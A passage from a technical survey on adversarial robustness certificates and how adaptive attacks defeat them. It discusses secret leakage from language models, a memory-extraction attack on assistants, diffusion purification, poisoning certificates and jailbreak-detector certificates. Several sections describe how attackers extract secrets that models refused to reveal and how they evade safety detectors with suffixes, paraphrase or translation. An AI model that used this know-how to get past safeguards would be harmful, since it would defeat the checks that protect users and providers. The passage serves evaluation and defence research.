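$$I(Z_1,\dots,Z_N;T) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} I(Z_n;T\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{n-1}).$$

Each term is the information a reply adds to the earlier ones. If the attacker repeats one query and the replies are independent given $T$, no reply adds more than the first, because later replies partly repeat what earlier ones revealed. When replies about a fair bit are wrong 10% of the time, one reply carries 0.531 bits and two carry 0.742 bits rather than 1.062. For targets with many possible values, Kaneko and Baldwin assume independent replies and set the total equal to $N$ times the information in one reply. The total is usually smaller, but their proof still holds because it needs only an upper limit.

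For adaptive attacks, however, the same step can overstate how many queries an attacker needs. Suppose a system holds a password with 16 equally likely values and a random 64-bit key. One kind of query reveals the password, which is 4 bits. Another submits a guess at the password and gets the key if the guess is right. A first guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right, so it yields 4.34 bits on average. This is the most that any first query leaks, and using it in Fano's inequality gives a minimum of more than 15 queries. An adaptive attacker needs only two, one to learn the password and one to submit it and get all 64 bits of the key.

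The paper defines its maximum before the conversation starts, so its proof misses this case. A sound version has to take the maximum over every query and everything the attacker might already have learned. If $C$ is that maximum, the bound for $K$ equally likely values is

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\log_2 K - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon\log_2(K-1)}{C}.$$

A handful of attacks is not enough to determine $C$. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to keep random numbers secret. The models refused all 160 direct requests and leaked nothing, so an estimate based on those requests would have put leakage at zero. The researchers then trained decoders on each model's replies to harmless, unrelated requests. On two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a decoder recovered every two-digit number in the test.

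These results are the best over 18 kinds of request, so they are closer to a maximum than to an average. Even so, the leakage estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was too low. The best decoder's log loss was 2.06 bits, compared with 6.64 bits for guessing, which suggests a leak of 4.58 bits, but recovering every number requires essentially the full 6.64 bits.

In tests on four-digit numbers, Fairoze and colleagues compared fixed requests with adaptive ones, which depended on the digits already recovered. Switching to adaptive requests raised the share of numbers recovered in full from 44% to 82% on Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it from 44% to 23% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. By Fano's inequality, recovering 44% of the numbers requires at least 4.9 bits of leakage per number, and recovering 82% requires at least 10.2, out of a possible 13.3. The Gemini result shows that an adaptive attack's failure to improve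 recovery is weak evidence that no query leaks more than those already tried.

A provider can also limit leakage by design. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes a bound on the expected amount of forbidden information an interaction reveals, and enforces it by returning an empty reply with some probability. If a service blanks 90% of replies at random, regardless of content, the expected information from every query, even the most revealing, falls to a tenth of what it would have been.

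Even when expected leakage is bounded, a single reply can occasionally reveal the whole secret. Suppose each reply has a 1 in 128 chance of containing a random 64-bit key and otherwise reveals nothing about it. The model then leaks 0.5 bits per query on average. An attacker needs 128 queries on average to get the key, but has a 1 in 128 chance of getting it on the first.

### Reading leakage from a failure rate

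In April 2026, *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to an attack on the memory of AI assistants. The attack gets a model to repeat personal details in disguised form, then recovers the originals from the reply. In the basic version, the attacker may try up to 20 candidates after each reply. The paper tested the attack on 560 cases covering seven kinds of private data, including social security numbers, phone numbers and addresses.

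Cui and colleagues rearrange the formula into $\log_2 \varepsilon \ge -I N$, plot the logarithm of the failure rate against the number of queries, and read the steepness of the curve as the number of bits each query reveals. On GPT-5.4 the steepness exceeded 1 bit per query and approached a reference line at 1.5 bits. The only reason they give for choosing 1.5 is that it fits "empirical observations", so the line can't serve as an independent limit on those observations.

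A query can leak more than 1 bit because the secret has many possible values. The paper instead attributes this to the reply containing many tokens.

The steepness also does not measure mutual information. On GPT-5.4, the basic version succeeded on the first attempt in 69.5% of cases. If the secret is a random nine-digit number, it has 29.9 bits of entropy. Narrowing it down to 20 candidates in 69.5% of cases then requires at least 17 bits per reply, by a version of Fano's inequality that allows several guesses. The reference line is lower than this by a factor of 11.

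The steepness also depends on where the curve starts. The failure rate fell from 100% before the attack to 30.5% after one attempt, a drop of 1.7 bits. Over the next four attempts it fell to 6.1%, an average of only 0.58 bits per attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the curve would be straight. The flattening suggests that some cases are harder than others, and a single figure for bits per query leaves out that variation.

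The curves still show that this attack works faster than the two older attacks, but so do the success rates, which don't require the formula. Cui and colleagues also found that their attack remained about as effective when GPT-5.4 chose its words less randomly. Kaneko and Baldwin had found that attacks needed more queries under this setting, and MBZUAI had recommended it to compensate for showing more of a model's output.

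## When the attack changes the information a guarantee relies on

Mutual information is a property of a joint distribution, and the attacker controls part of that distribution. Suppose the label is a fair bit and each image shows it twice, in the top half and in the bottom half. The threat model lets the attacker replace one half with random pixels. Existing attacks replace the top half, so a defender builds a network that reads only the bottom half. Under those attacks, the network's features carry 1 bit about the label, which is enough for perfect accuracy. An attacker who learns how the network works replaces the bottom half instead, and the features then carry no information about the label. The 1-bit measurement no longer applies, even though the network and the threat model haven't changed.

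A certificate based on the information that remains under one attack is therefore unsafe, because another permitted attack may leave less. Impossibility bounds don't have this problem, because an adaptive attacker can still use the attack behind them. Defenders made a related mistake with the methods PASS was meant to replace, when they treated their own adversary's failure as a measure of leakage. Bottleneck models usually limit information on unaltered images, but an attacker replaces those images with altered ones.

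### Defences that keep a secret

Some defences choose a transformation at random, apply it to every input and keep the choice secret. Let $W$ be the secret, $A$ the attack, and let success be a number from 0 to 1. For comparison, take a blind attacker who uses the same mix of attacks but chooses them independently of $W$. The average of a number between 0 and 1 can differ between two distributions by at most their total variation, and Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation by the KL divergence. Here that divergence is $I(W;A)$, so

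$$\text{success} \;\le\; \text{blind success} + \sqrt{\frac{I(W;A)}{2}},$$

with the information in nats. An attack can't contain more information about the secret than the attacker has learned, so the attacker's knowledge can replace $I(W;A)$ in the formula.

Suppose there are 16 equally likely transformations, and an attacker with no information about which one is used succeeds 5% of the time. If the attacker learns 0.1 bits (0.069 nats) about the transformation, the bound allows the success rate to rise by up to 19 percentage points. At 2 bits, it allows a rise of up to 83 points. At 4 bits, the attacker knows the transformation, and the bound is vacuous because it allows a rise of 118 points.

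These figures are limits rather than predictions. In one case that fits the description, each of the 16 transformations has a matching attack that succeeds against it 80% of the time and fails against the other 15. An attacker who doesn't know which transformation is in use then succeeds 5% of the time. The last column of the table assumes that the attacker sometimes learns the transformation exactly and otherwise learns nothing.

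| Information learned | Limit from the formula | Sharper limit | Success in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 24% | 15% | 7% |
| 2 bits | 88% | 67% | 43% |
| 4 bits | none | 97% | 80% |

By the data processing inequality, the KL divergence from a coin with the informed attacker's success rate to a coin with the blind rate is at most $I(W;A)$. The sharper limit is the highest success rate that satisfies this condition directly, without Pinsker's inequality. Even this limit is well above the success rate in the example, partly because it must also hold for attackers who use the same information more efficiently. An attacker who always learns which group of four contains the transformation also has 2 bits but uses them less efficiently than the attacker in the example, and succeeds only 20% of the time.

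### Fresh randomness for each query

If the defence keeps the same secret, an attacker can gather information about it over multiple queries, as happens with a language model's hidden prompt. The attacker in the example could also try the 16 matching attacks in turn.

If the defence draws a new secret after each input arrives, the attack can't depend on that draw, so $I(W;A)=0$ and the attacker can do no better than blind success. Blind success here means the best attack's success rate averaged over draws, because the attacker still knows how the defence makes them. Testing an attack that ignores the defence can greatly underestimate this rate.

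*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters for AI agents that read web-shop pages. When the attacker didn't know which transformation the agent applied, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added Gaussian noise. When the attacker knew the transformation and attacked through it, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but the uncertainty intervals before and after don't overlap. The noise result is more instructive because the attacker knew only the noise distribution, and the evaluation used fresh noise. Popovic and colleagues had removed the apparent benefit of Parametric Noise Injection, also without knowing which noise the network would draw.

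Fresh randomness also gives the attacker a new chance with each attempt. If an altered input succeeds on 5% of draws, independently, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 90% chance in 45. With a fixed secret and no other randomness, resubmitting the same input would give the same answer.

### What DiffPure's theorem proves

Diffusion purification combines fresh randomness with an information-theoretic argument. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, removes the noise step by step with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The added noise is meant to drown out the attacker's change, and the diffusion model is meant to restore a natural image.

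Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noise has been added for time $t$, and $q_t$ the same for attacked images. Their Theorem 3.1 states that

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\,D(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\;\le\;0,$$

so more noise brings the two distributions closer in KL divergence. This is a case of the data processing inequality, because both distributions go through the same noisy process. *LoRID* (2024) proves a version for separate noise steps using the chain rule. The divergence before a step equals the divergence after it plus a remainder that can't be negative.

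The theorem is correct, but it doesn't certify any prediction because it compares distributions of images without their labels. Suppose inputs are −1 for class A and 1 for class B, both classes are equally common, and the attacker can move each input by 2. The attacker can then swap the two values. The distribution of inputs stays the same, so the KL divergence is zero even before noise is added, but a classifier that was always right now misclassifies every input.

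The theorem also doesn't give the size of the divergence at the noise level used. For CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds noise for a tenth of the full diffusion time. With the standard noise schedule and pixel values from −1 to 1, this reduces the image's contrast to 95% of the original and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. If an attacker changes every pixel value by the permitted 8/255 of its range, the divergence between the noisy versions of the clean and attacked images is still about 52 nats. Their total variation distance is almost 1, so the noise hardly limits what the attacker can do to a single image. More noise would reduce the divergence but also erase the content that the classifier needs.

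Nie and colleagues infer that, for any chosen threshold, some noise level brings the divergence below it. That level depends on $q$, the distribution a particular attack produces. An adaptive attacker can produce a different $q$ with a larger divergence at the same noise level.

A second theorem in the paper bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound is the size of the attacker's change plus two positive terms, so it can't show that purification removes any of the change. With the CIFAR-10 settings and 99% confidence, the first of these terms alone is about eight times the largest permitted change.

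Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked images farther from the originals. PGD had moved CIFAR-10 images a straight-line distance of about 1.1 from the originals, and a standard diffusion purifier left them 3.6 away. Purification did bring the attacked set closer to the clean set in Fréchet inception distance, a common measure of how far apart two sets of images are. But across purifiers and noise levels, a smaller Fréchet distance didn't consistently go with higher accuracy under attack.

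*ADBM* (2024), a later purifier, has a stronger theorem, which bounds the expected distance to the clean image by the purifier's training loss. Its developers say they can't derive a comparable guarantee for DiffPure. But the training loss is an average over the altered images used in training. An attacker who adapts to the finished purifier can produce images with a higher loss, so this guarantee has the same weakness.

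### The attacks on DiffPure

DiffPure has no certificate, so its robustness has to be measured by attacking it, and purifiers are hard to attack. Computing gradients requires differentiating through many denoising steps, and storing them all can take more memory than a computer has. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs little memory. They ran AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 images, with changes of up to 8/255 and gradients averaged over 20 noise draws. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy, about 5 points more than the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, it kept between 40.9% and 44.4%, depending on the classifier.

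In one of their own tests, replacing the random denoising steps with deterministic ones raised ordinary accuracy slightly but lowered accuracy under attack to 39.86%. This is a reason for caution, because the randomness could have either made the defence more robust or made the attack weaker, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, showed that the attack was too weak. The adjoint method is exact in theory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. To compute gradients, Lee and Kim replaced the purifier with a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. Under 200 steps of PGD with 20 noise draws per step, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. The surrogate gradients aren't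 exact either, but an attack doesn't need exact gradients to show that an altered image causes an error.

The robust accuracy of another purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. The higher figure came from backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real purifier forwards but calculates the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation suits JPEG compression and simple filters, which change an image little, but fails for diffusion purifiers because they make large structured changes even to clean images.

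A purifier's answer varies between runs. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that testing one run therefore understates the danger from an attacker who resubmits the same image. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) agree in *DiffBreak* and also report errors in the gradient code behind earlier evaluations, including *DiffHammer*'s. In some code, for instance, rounding made the time steps in the gradient calculation differ from those in the purifier. Kassis and colleagues fixed these errors and reran AutoAttack on 256 images.

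When one run decided the result, accuracy was 48.05%, close to Lee and Kim's figure. The large drop came from changing what counts as a success:

| Evaluation on CIFAR-10 | What the defence had to get right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, adjoint gradients | One run | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, surrogate gradients | One run | 46.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues, corrected gradients | One run | 48.1% |
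| Kassis and colleagues, corrected gradients | Majority of 10 runs | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues, corrected gradients | All 10 runs | 17.2% |

The rows aren't exactly comparable, because the evaluations used different attack settings and not always the same classifier. In the last row, the attack runs for 100 steps, checks ten purified copies at each step and stops at the first error, so the attacker gets up to 1,000 chances per image rather than ten. With that many chances, an image whose copies fail independently 0.1% of the time, for whatever reason, would count as broken 63% of the time. In a separate test, Kassis and colleagues purified only the final image, 20 times, and counted any error as a success for the attack. Accuracy was 30.86%.

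The majority vote is a better defence than a single run, but it also lost more than half of its accuracy. Kassis and colleagues conclude that earlier attacks designed for purifiers offer no advantage once the gradients are correct. The data support this for the majority vote on DiffPure, where *DiffHammer*'s attack with corrected gradients left 38.3% accuracy. Under the stricter count, however, the same attack left 10.2% instead of 17.2%, a difference of 18 images out of 256 that is hard to attribute to chance alone. Because any successful attack counts under that rule, 10.2% is the better estimate.

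They also describe an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits them by a measure of visual similarity, not to 8/255 per pixel. It left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy, even with a majority vote over 128 copies. This is strong evidence against relying on the defence in practice, but it doesn't measure the adversarial loss for changes of up to 8/255.

To explain these results, Kassis and colleagues offer a theorem that describes the attack as changing the diffusion model's weights so that the model itself produces adversarial images. The output of each denoising step depends on the image, so an attacker who differentiates through all the steps can steer that output without actually changing the weights. The proof explains why a purifier's success on natural images may not carry over to attacked ones. It doesn't contradict Theorem 3.1 of Nie and colleagues, which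 concerns only the added noise.

### An attacker who knows the noise

Liu and Wei measured how much of a purifier's apparent robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the noise. They fixed the random numbers during the attack and reused them in the test. Accuracy for a standard diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10 was then 23.7% under PGD. With fresh random numbers, accuracy was 71.9%, or 59.3% when PGD averaged its gradients over several draws.

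They also created attacks for one fixed set of random numbers and tested them on another, which matches the blind attacker in the bound for secret randomness. Accuracy under this blind attack was 77.4%, so it caused errors on 22.6% of images, compared with 76.3% for the informed attack. According to the bound, that increase of 53.7 points requires at least 0.83 bits of information about the noise, and an attacker who knows all the random numbers has far more.

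Liu and Wei call the 23.7% the genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking, another name for gradient obfuscation. This is too strong for a service that draws fresh noise after receiving the image. For such a service,

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb E_W\big[L(f_W(x'),y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E_W\Big[\max_{x'}\;L(f_W(x'),y)\Big].$$

The left side is the adversarial loss when the attacker must choose one image for all draws, and the right side is the loss when the attacker can choose a different image for each draw. An attack with known noise estimates the right side from below, so it does not bound the left side in either direction. For fresh noise, the attack with averaged gradients shows only that the adversarial loss is at least 40.7%. The 23.7% figure would be relevant to a service that fixed its random seed to make its answers reproducible.

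With the noise fixed, they found that robustness closely followed how much the purifier shrinks small random changes to the image. Adding noise for 10 of the model's 1,000 steps shrank a change to 55% of its size, and accuracy under attack was 0.1%. With 150 steps, the change shrank to 20% of its size, and accuracy was 35.3%. This shrinkage predicts robustness better than the distance between distributions does, but it is an average over random changes, so it can't certify robustness to the worst one.

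### Purifiers from 2025 and 2026

Weaker tests are tempting because these attacks take so much computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) first attacked a purifier using approximate gradients from a second network. On 100 images with changes of up to 8/255, accuracy stayed at 69%, although earlier work had lowered it to 42% with changes half as large. A stronger attack on a purifier with only nine denoising steps reduced average accuracy to 28.1% on 64 images that the classifier had initially got right. That attack ran for two days on two A100s, which are high-end machine-learning chips.

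Kassis and colleagues give a more extreme case, MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. Its developers had reported 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but standard software drops the gradients that pass through the guidance unless the user asks for them. With those gradients restored, a majority vote over 128 copies was 25.78% accurate.

*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, May 2026) proposed a purifier that repeatedly adjusts the image towards a combination of diffusion outputs at several noise levels. The version with two levels kept 88.27% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 51.25% for DiffPure. The attack used a one-step approximation of the purifier's gradient. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the purifier's full calculation on 128 images, accuracy fell to 71.09%, so the simpler attack had missed many errors.

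A variant that also uses a learned model of adversarial changes did better, with 87.50% under the full attack. It also kept 90.10% under the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*, which reduced a DiffPure variant to 0%. The defence's own developers produced these results using small samples, with 64 images for the smooth attack. The simpler version's drop from 88% to 71% is a reason to wait for independent attacks before accepting the higher figures.

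### A certificate against an attacker who adapts

A guarantee can avoid this cycle if it covers the attacker's reactions from the start. Smoothing certificates do so for a fixed image, because they hold for every change within the radius. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a model that keeps learning from new data while an attacker watches, as could happen when a company regularly updates a language model using feedback from the public. Earlier certificates against poisoned training data, such as those for backdoor attacks, assume that the attacker alters the data once, before training.

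At each step, the learner updates its parameters $\theta$ using one new data point. With a fixed probability $\epsilon$ the point comes from the attacker, who may choose any value in a permitted set $\mathcal A$ after seeing everything the learner has done so far. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the loss that the attacker wants to raise, and let $\theta'$ be the parameters after the next update. For any function $\lambda$ of the parameters, the long-run average loss is at most

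$$\sup_{\theta,\;z\in\mathcal A}\Big\{\mathbb E\big[\lambda(\theta')\mid\theta,z\big]+\ell(\theta)-\lambda(\theta)\Big\}.$$

In the long run the distribution of the parameters stops changing, so $\lambda$ has the same average before and after an update. Adding the difference to the loss therefore leaves the average loss unchanged, so the average loss can't exceed the largest possible value of the sum. The formula takes the worst poisoned point for every state the learner could be in, so the bound holds even if the attacker watches the learner. Any $\lambda$ gives a valid certificate, so we can choose $\lambda$ to make the bound as low as possible.

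Suppose a learner estimates the mean of data whose true mean is 0 and variance is 1, moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new point. The attacker supplies 5% of the points and must keep them between −3 and 3. Without poisoning, the average squared error is 0.053. An attacker who always submits 3 raises the error to 0.095. An attacker who watches the estimate and always pushes it further from zero raises the error to about 0.11. With $\lambda(\theta)=6.6\,\theta^2$, the certificate bounds the error at 0.124, slightly above the error this adaptive attack causes.

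The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't choose when to act, so a deliberate burst of poisoned points at a critical moment is outside the threat model. It also assumes that the permitted set limits how extreme a poisoned point can be. The bound covers only the long-run average loss, so the loss may be much higher for a while. Calculating the bound requires the distribution of the clean data, which an online learner usually doesn't know in advance. Bose and colleagues therefore tune the learner on simulated distributions that they assume resemble the real one.

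The calculation is also hard for complex models. The theorem applies to any learning rule of this form, but the paper gives a practical calculation only for mean estimation and linear classifiers. Applying the theorem to the language models that motivate the work would require finding the supremum over billions of parameters.

Defences that lower the certificate, such as adding noise to each update or using regularization to pull the parameters towards zero, can also make the model less accurate. In the example of the mean, regularization strong enough to halve the influence of the poisoned points would also halve the estimate, so a true mean of 2 would come out as 1 even without an attacker. Bose and colleagues choose the settings by minimizing the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the certificate, and the user has to choose that multiple.

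## Attacks outside the certified conditions

A certificate limits the loss only for changes that its threat model allows, and only if the software computes what the proof describes. When either condition fails, an attack can beat a certified model without contradicting the theorem. Many other published attacks defeat defences that never had a certificate, so they contradict earlier measurements but not proved bounds.

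### Wrong answers with strong certificates

A smoothing certificate guarantees that every input within a certain radius of the received one gets the same answer. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, or that the received input is close to an unaltered one. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) exploited this with the Shadow Attack, which searches for an altered image that looks natural but gets a wrong answer with a large certified radius.

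The attack penalizes three kinds of visible change instead of setting a fixed limit on distance from the original image: abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large average shifts in a colour channel, and changes that differ between red, green and blue. Smooth patches of lighter or darker pixels incur little penalty even when the total distance is large. Against randomized smoothing, the attack lowers the average loss for a chosen wrong class over 400 noisy copies of the image, because a class predicted for nearly every copy gets a large certified radius.

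When the attack could change the three colour channels separately, it succeeded on every validation image where the smoothed classifier didn't abstain. The table gives the average certified radii.

| Dataset | Noise $\sigma$ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
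| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images had larger certified radii on average, but on ImageNet this is true only at the lowest noise level. They tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

These results are consistent with the smoothing theorem. If an image has a correct answer certified to radius 0.47 and its altered version has a wrong answer certified to radius 0.65, the two certified balls can't overlap. The images must therefore be at least 1.12 apart, well beyond the 0.47 radius that the first certificate covers.

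The attack also worked against CROWN-IBP, which certifies an image by bounding the values each layer can take when every pixel changes by up to a fixed amount. With a limit of 2/255, the larger networks misclassified and certified 50% of attacked images, while they correctly classified and certified only 46% of natural images. (The 50% figure is from the paper's table; the text gives roughly 15%.) A user who treats a certificate as a sign that the label is correct would therefore often be misled by these images.

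### Rounding errors

Proofs of robustness assume exact arithmetic, but computers round each result to a fixed number of digits. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the distance from an input $x$ to the decision boundary is $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|$, so no smaller change can alter the predicted class. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for cases where rounding made the computed distance slightly too large. They moved the input towards the boundary by the computed distance, then tried neighbouring floating-point values until the predicted class changed.

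The success rate should always be zero, but on random linear classifiers this attack succeeded about 50% of the time, because rounding makes the computed radius too large in about half of all cases. That test also measured the attack's size with ordinary rounding. With a guaranteed upper limit on the size, the success rate was about 5%. On linear classifiers for MNIST digits, the highest rates with these two measurements were 23.24% and 0.16%, respectively.

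Jin and colleagues also tested two neural network verifiers, again measuring the attack's size with ordinary rounding. β-CROWN wrongly certified 2.6% of the attacked images on a network with one hidden unit. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly certified 15.83% on an ordinary network with 100 hidden units.

Rounding errors usually have little effect on reported accuracy. In one MNIST example, the certified radius and the size of the attack differed only in the 13th decimal place. But subtracting a small safety margin from the certified radius isn't a general solution, because rounding errors grow with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. For one artificial classifier, the error in the radius reached about 1,000.

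The proposed repair is interval arithmetic. The computer stores a lower and an upper limit for each number, rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up at every step, and reports the lower limit for the radius. With this change, attacks on the random linear classifiers never succeeded. Jin and colleagues prove that the method works for any certificate whose operations all have interval versions, but they demonstrate it only for linear classifiers.

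Rounding can cause much larger errors in randomized smoothing. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value and rounds the sum, some floating-point numbers can't be reached from that value, whatever the noise, so it may be possible to tell from the result which value it started from. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a classifier that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and returns A if the number is unchanged. It returned A for essentially all noisy copies of 210/255 but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. With noise of 0.5, the usual Clopper–Pearson bound certified a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, even though the smoothed classifier returns a different class at 0, which is only 0.82 away. A simpler bound that gives smaller radii still certified 1.26.

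The smoothing proof fails in floating-point arithmetic because it requires noisy copies of nearby inputs to be hard to tell apart. Voráček and Hein found that, with noise of standard deviation 1, most pixel values can be changed by at most 2/255 so that at least 1% of the original value's noisy versions could not have come from the new value. If an attacker makes such a change to half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that a noisy copy of the original could also have come from the changed image is at most $0.99^{1536}$, or about 2 in 10 million. In exact arithmetic, the total variation distance between the two distributions of noisy copies would be at most 0.12.

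They used this effect to build a classifier that received certificates of radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, even though each image had an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company could hide such a classifier inside an ordinary network and get strong certificates on a test set it knew in advance.

Voráček and Hein also give a smoothing procedure that is sound in floating-point arithmetic. It adds almost no computation for 8-bit images and assumes only a source of fair coin tosses. On the classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to the usual ones, which suggests that rounding had not noticeably inflated the usual certificates, although it caused large errors on classifiers designed to exploit it.

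### False certificates from sampling

Jin and colleagues also attacked smoothed classifiers, with success rates of up to 21.11% on certified images when the votes came from only 100 noisy copies. With 10,000 copies and the same noise level, the rate was 4.79%. These rates don't isolate the effect of rounding errors, because chance alone could change some close votes. Each answer came from a random sample, and an attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 altered images changed the answer.

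Even without rounding, each smoothing certificate normally has up to a 0.1% chance of overstating the winning class's share of the vote. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of $m$ certificates relies on an overstated vote is at most

$$1-0.999^m.$$

This is 39% for 500 inputs, 63% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 10,000. The actual probability that an attack exists may be much lower, because a network can be more robust than its vote guarantees.

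Overstated votes have little effect on certified accuracy. Among 10,000 inputs, the expected number is at most 10, so they inflate certified accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points on average. Overstated votes matter more for the claim that every certificate is valid. An analyst can make that claim with 99.9% confidence by dividing the permitted failure probability by the number of inputs, as Zargarbashi and colleagues do for their calibration images.

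Correcting for the number of inputs reduces the certified radius only slightly. With 10,000 inputs, the correction lowers the permitted failure probability for each input to one in ten million. If 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of an input get the same label and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the certified radius falls from about 0.632 to 0.627. The largest possible radius, reached when all copies get the same label, falls from 1.91 to 1.80.

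However, the correction assumes a known number of tests. If a service draws fresh noise for each submission, an attacker can resubmit the same image until one attempt produces a false certificate. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing one, the attacker has an even chance of success within 693 attempts. A false certificate usually overstates the radius only slightly, so the attack mainly helps with images whose true radius is just below what the service requires.

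### What a certificate on tokens covers

Certificates for language models usually limit how many words or tokens an attacker may change. One method makes many copies of a request, hides random tokens in each, and counts how many copies a detector flags as harmful. If each token is hidden with probability $\beta$ and the attacker replaces $d$ tokens, then all the replaced tokens are hidden with probability $\beta^d$. In that case the original and altered copies are identical, so the share of flagged copies can fall by at most $1-\beta^d$.

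Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, calculate such limits for any kind of random change to the text. They rank the noisy texts by the ratio of each text's probability under the altered request to its probability under the original, as in the Neyman–Pearson argument for images. The limit is tight if all that is known about the detector is how often it flags noisy copies of the original.

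They also attacked existing defences to get an upper limit on robustness, the share of harmful requests that a defence withstands. Their white-box attack adds 20 tokens to the request. It improves on an earlier attack by ensuring that the model reads the same tokens the attack optimized. Across three open models, the four deterministic defences had 0% robustness, except for one that had 2% on one model. Three randomized defences had between 62% and 88%.

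Chen and colleagues consider the figures for randomized defences far too high. A short suffix telling the model not to answer the question can make a safety detector accept a harmful request, so a detector shouldn't be expected to withstand every 20-token suffix. The attack probably failed because the randomness disrupted its search, as happened with attacks on randomized image defences.

The certified lower limits are much smaller. The average certificate covered 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the request for a detector based on GPT-4o, and a suffix of 6.41 tokens for one based on Llama-3-8B. (The abstract attributes both figures to GPT-4o, but the table gives the second for Llama-3-8B.) So neither the attacks nor the certificates establish how robust the randomized defences are to a 20-token suffix.

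The suffix certificates also require a very sensitive detector. The 6.41-token result uses $\beta=0.25$, so all six tokens of a six-token suffix are hidden in only 1 of 4,096 copies. Even if the detector flags every noisy copy of the original request, the certificate guarantees only that it will flag at least 0.024% of the altered request's copies. The service must therefore refuse any request with that small a share of flagged copies, and in the worst case a check of 100 copies would find a flagged one only 2.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues could use such a low threshold because their detector raised no false alarms on several sets of normal requests.

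The certificate applies to the detector's decision about the request. It doesn't limit what the language model would write if a harmful request got through. Chen and colleagues also define a certificate for the model's output, but say it may not give a useful bound.

Counting token edits is also a poor way to tell whether two requests mean the same thing. Replacing one word turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake", so a detector certified against every one-word change would have to flag the harmless request too. Chen and colleagues estimate that such changes in meaning limit the average radius to 2.12 tokens on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The 2.02 for GPT-4o is therefore close to the estimated maximum, though the gaps were larger for longer requests.

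An attacker can also keep the meaning while changing nearly every token, for example by paraphrasing the request, translating it or presenting it as part of a story. The new version of a 15-token request may differ from the original in all 15 positions, and a certificate for two replacements guarantees nothing about the new version. Adding even one word at the beginning shifts all the later tokens, which can count as a replacement in every position.

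A certificate can cover insertions and deletions, but the service certifies the text it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain that protection against an attacker who inserts tokens therefore requires a certificate for deletions, because deleting those tokens restores the original request.

### A jailbreak certificate with the wrong condition

In February 2026, Cheng, Yang and colleagues claimed much larger certified radii in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their defence hides a random selection of the user's tokens but keeps the developer's instructions and the chat template intact. A model trained on such incomplete requests classifies many versions of each request as safe or harmful, and the defence uses the majority classification. With 70% of the user's tokens visible, GCG, an attack that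 uses gradients to choose tokens, succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 84.2% on the undefended model. They reported an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens.

The proof uses the probability $\rho$ that all $r$ changed tokens are hidden. When at least one is visible, the model may give any answer. The share of votes for the right answer can fall by up to $1-\rho$, and the share for the wrong answer can rise by the same amount. The right answer keeps its majority if it leads by more than $2(1-\rho)$. Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem and algorithm use $1-2\rho$, which is smaller by 1.

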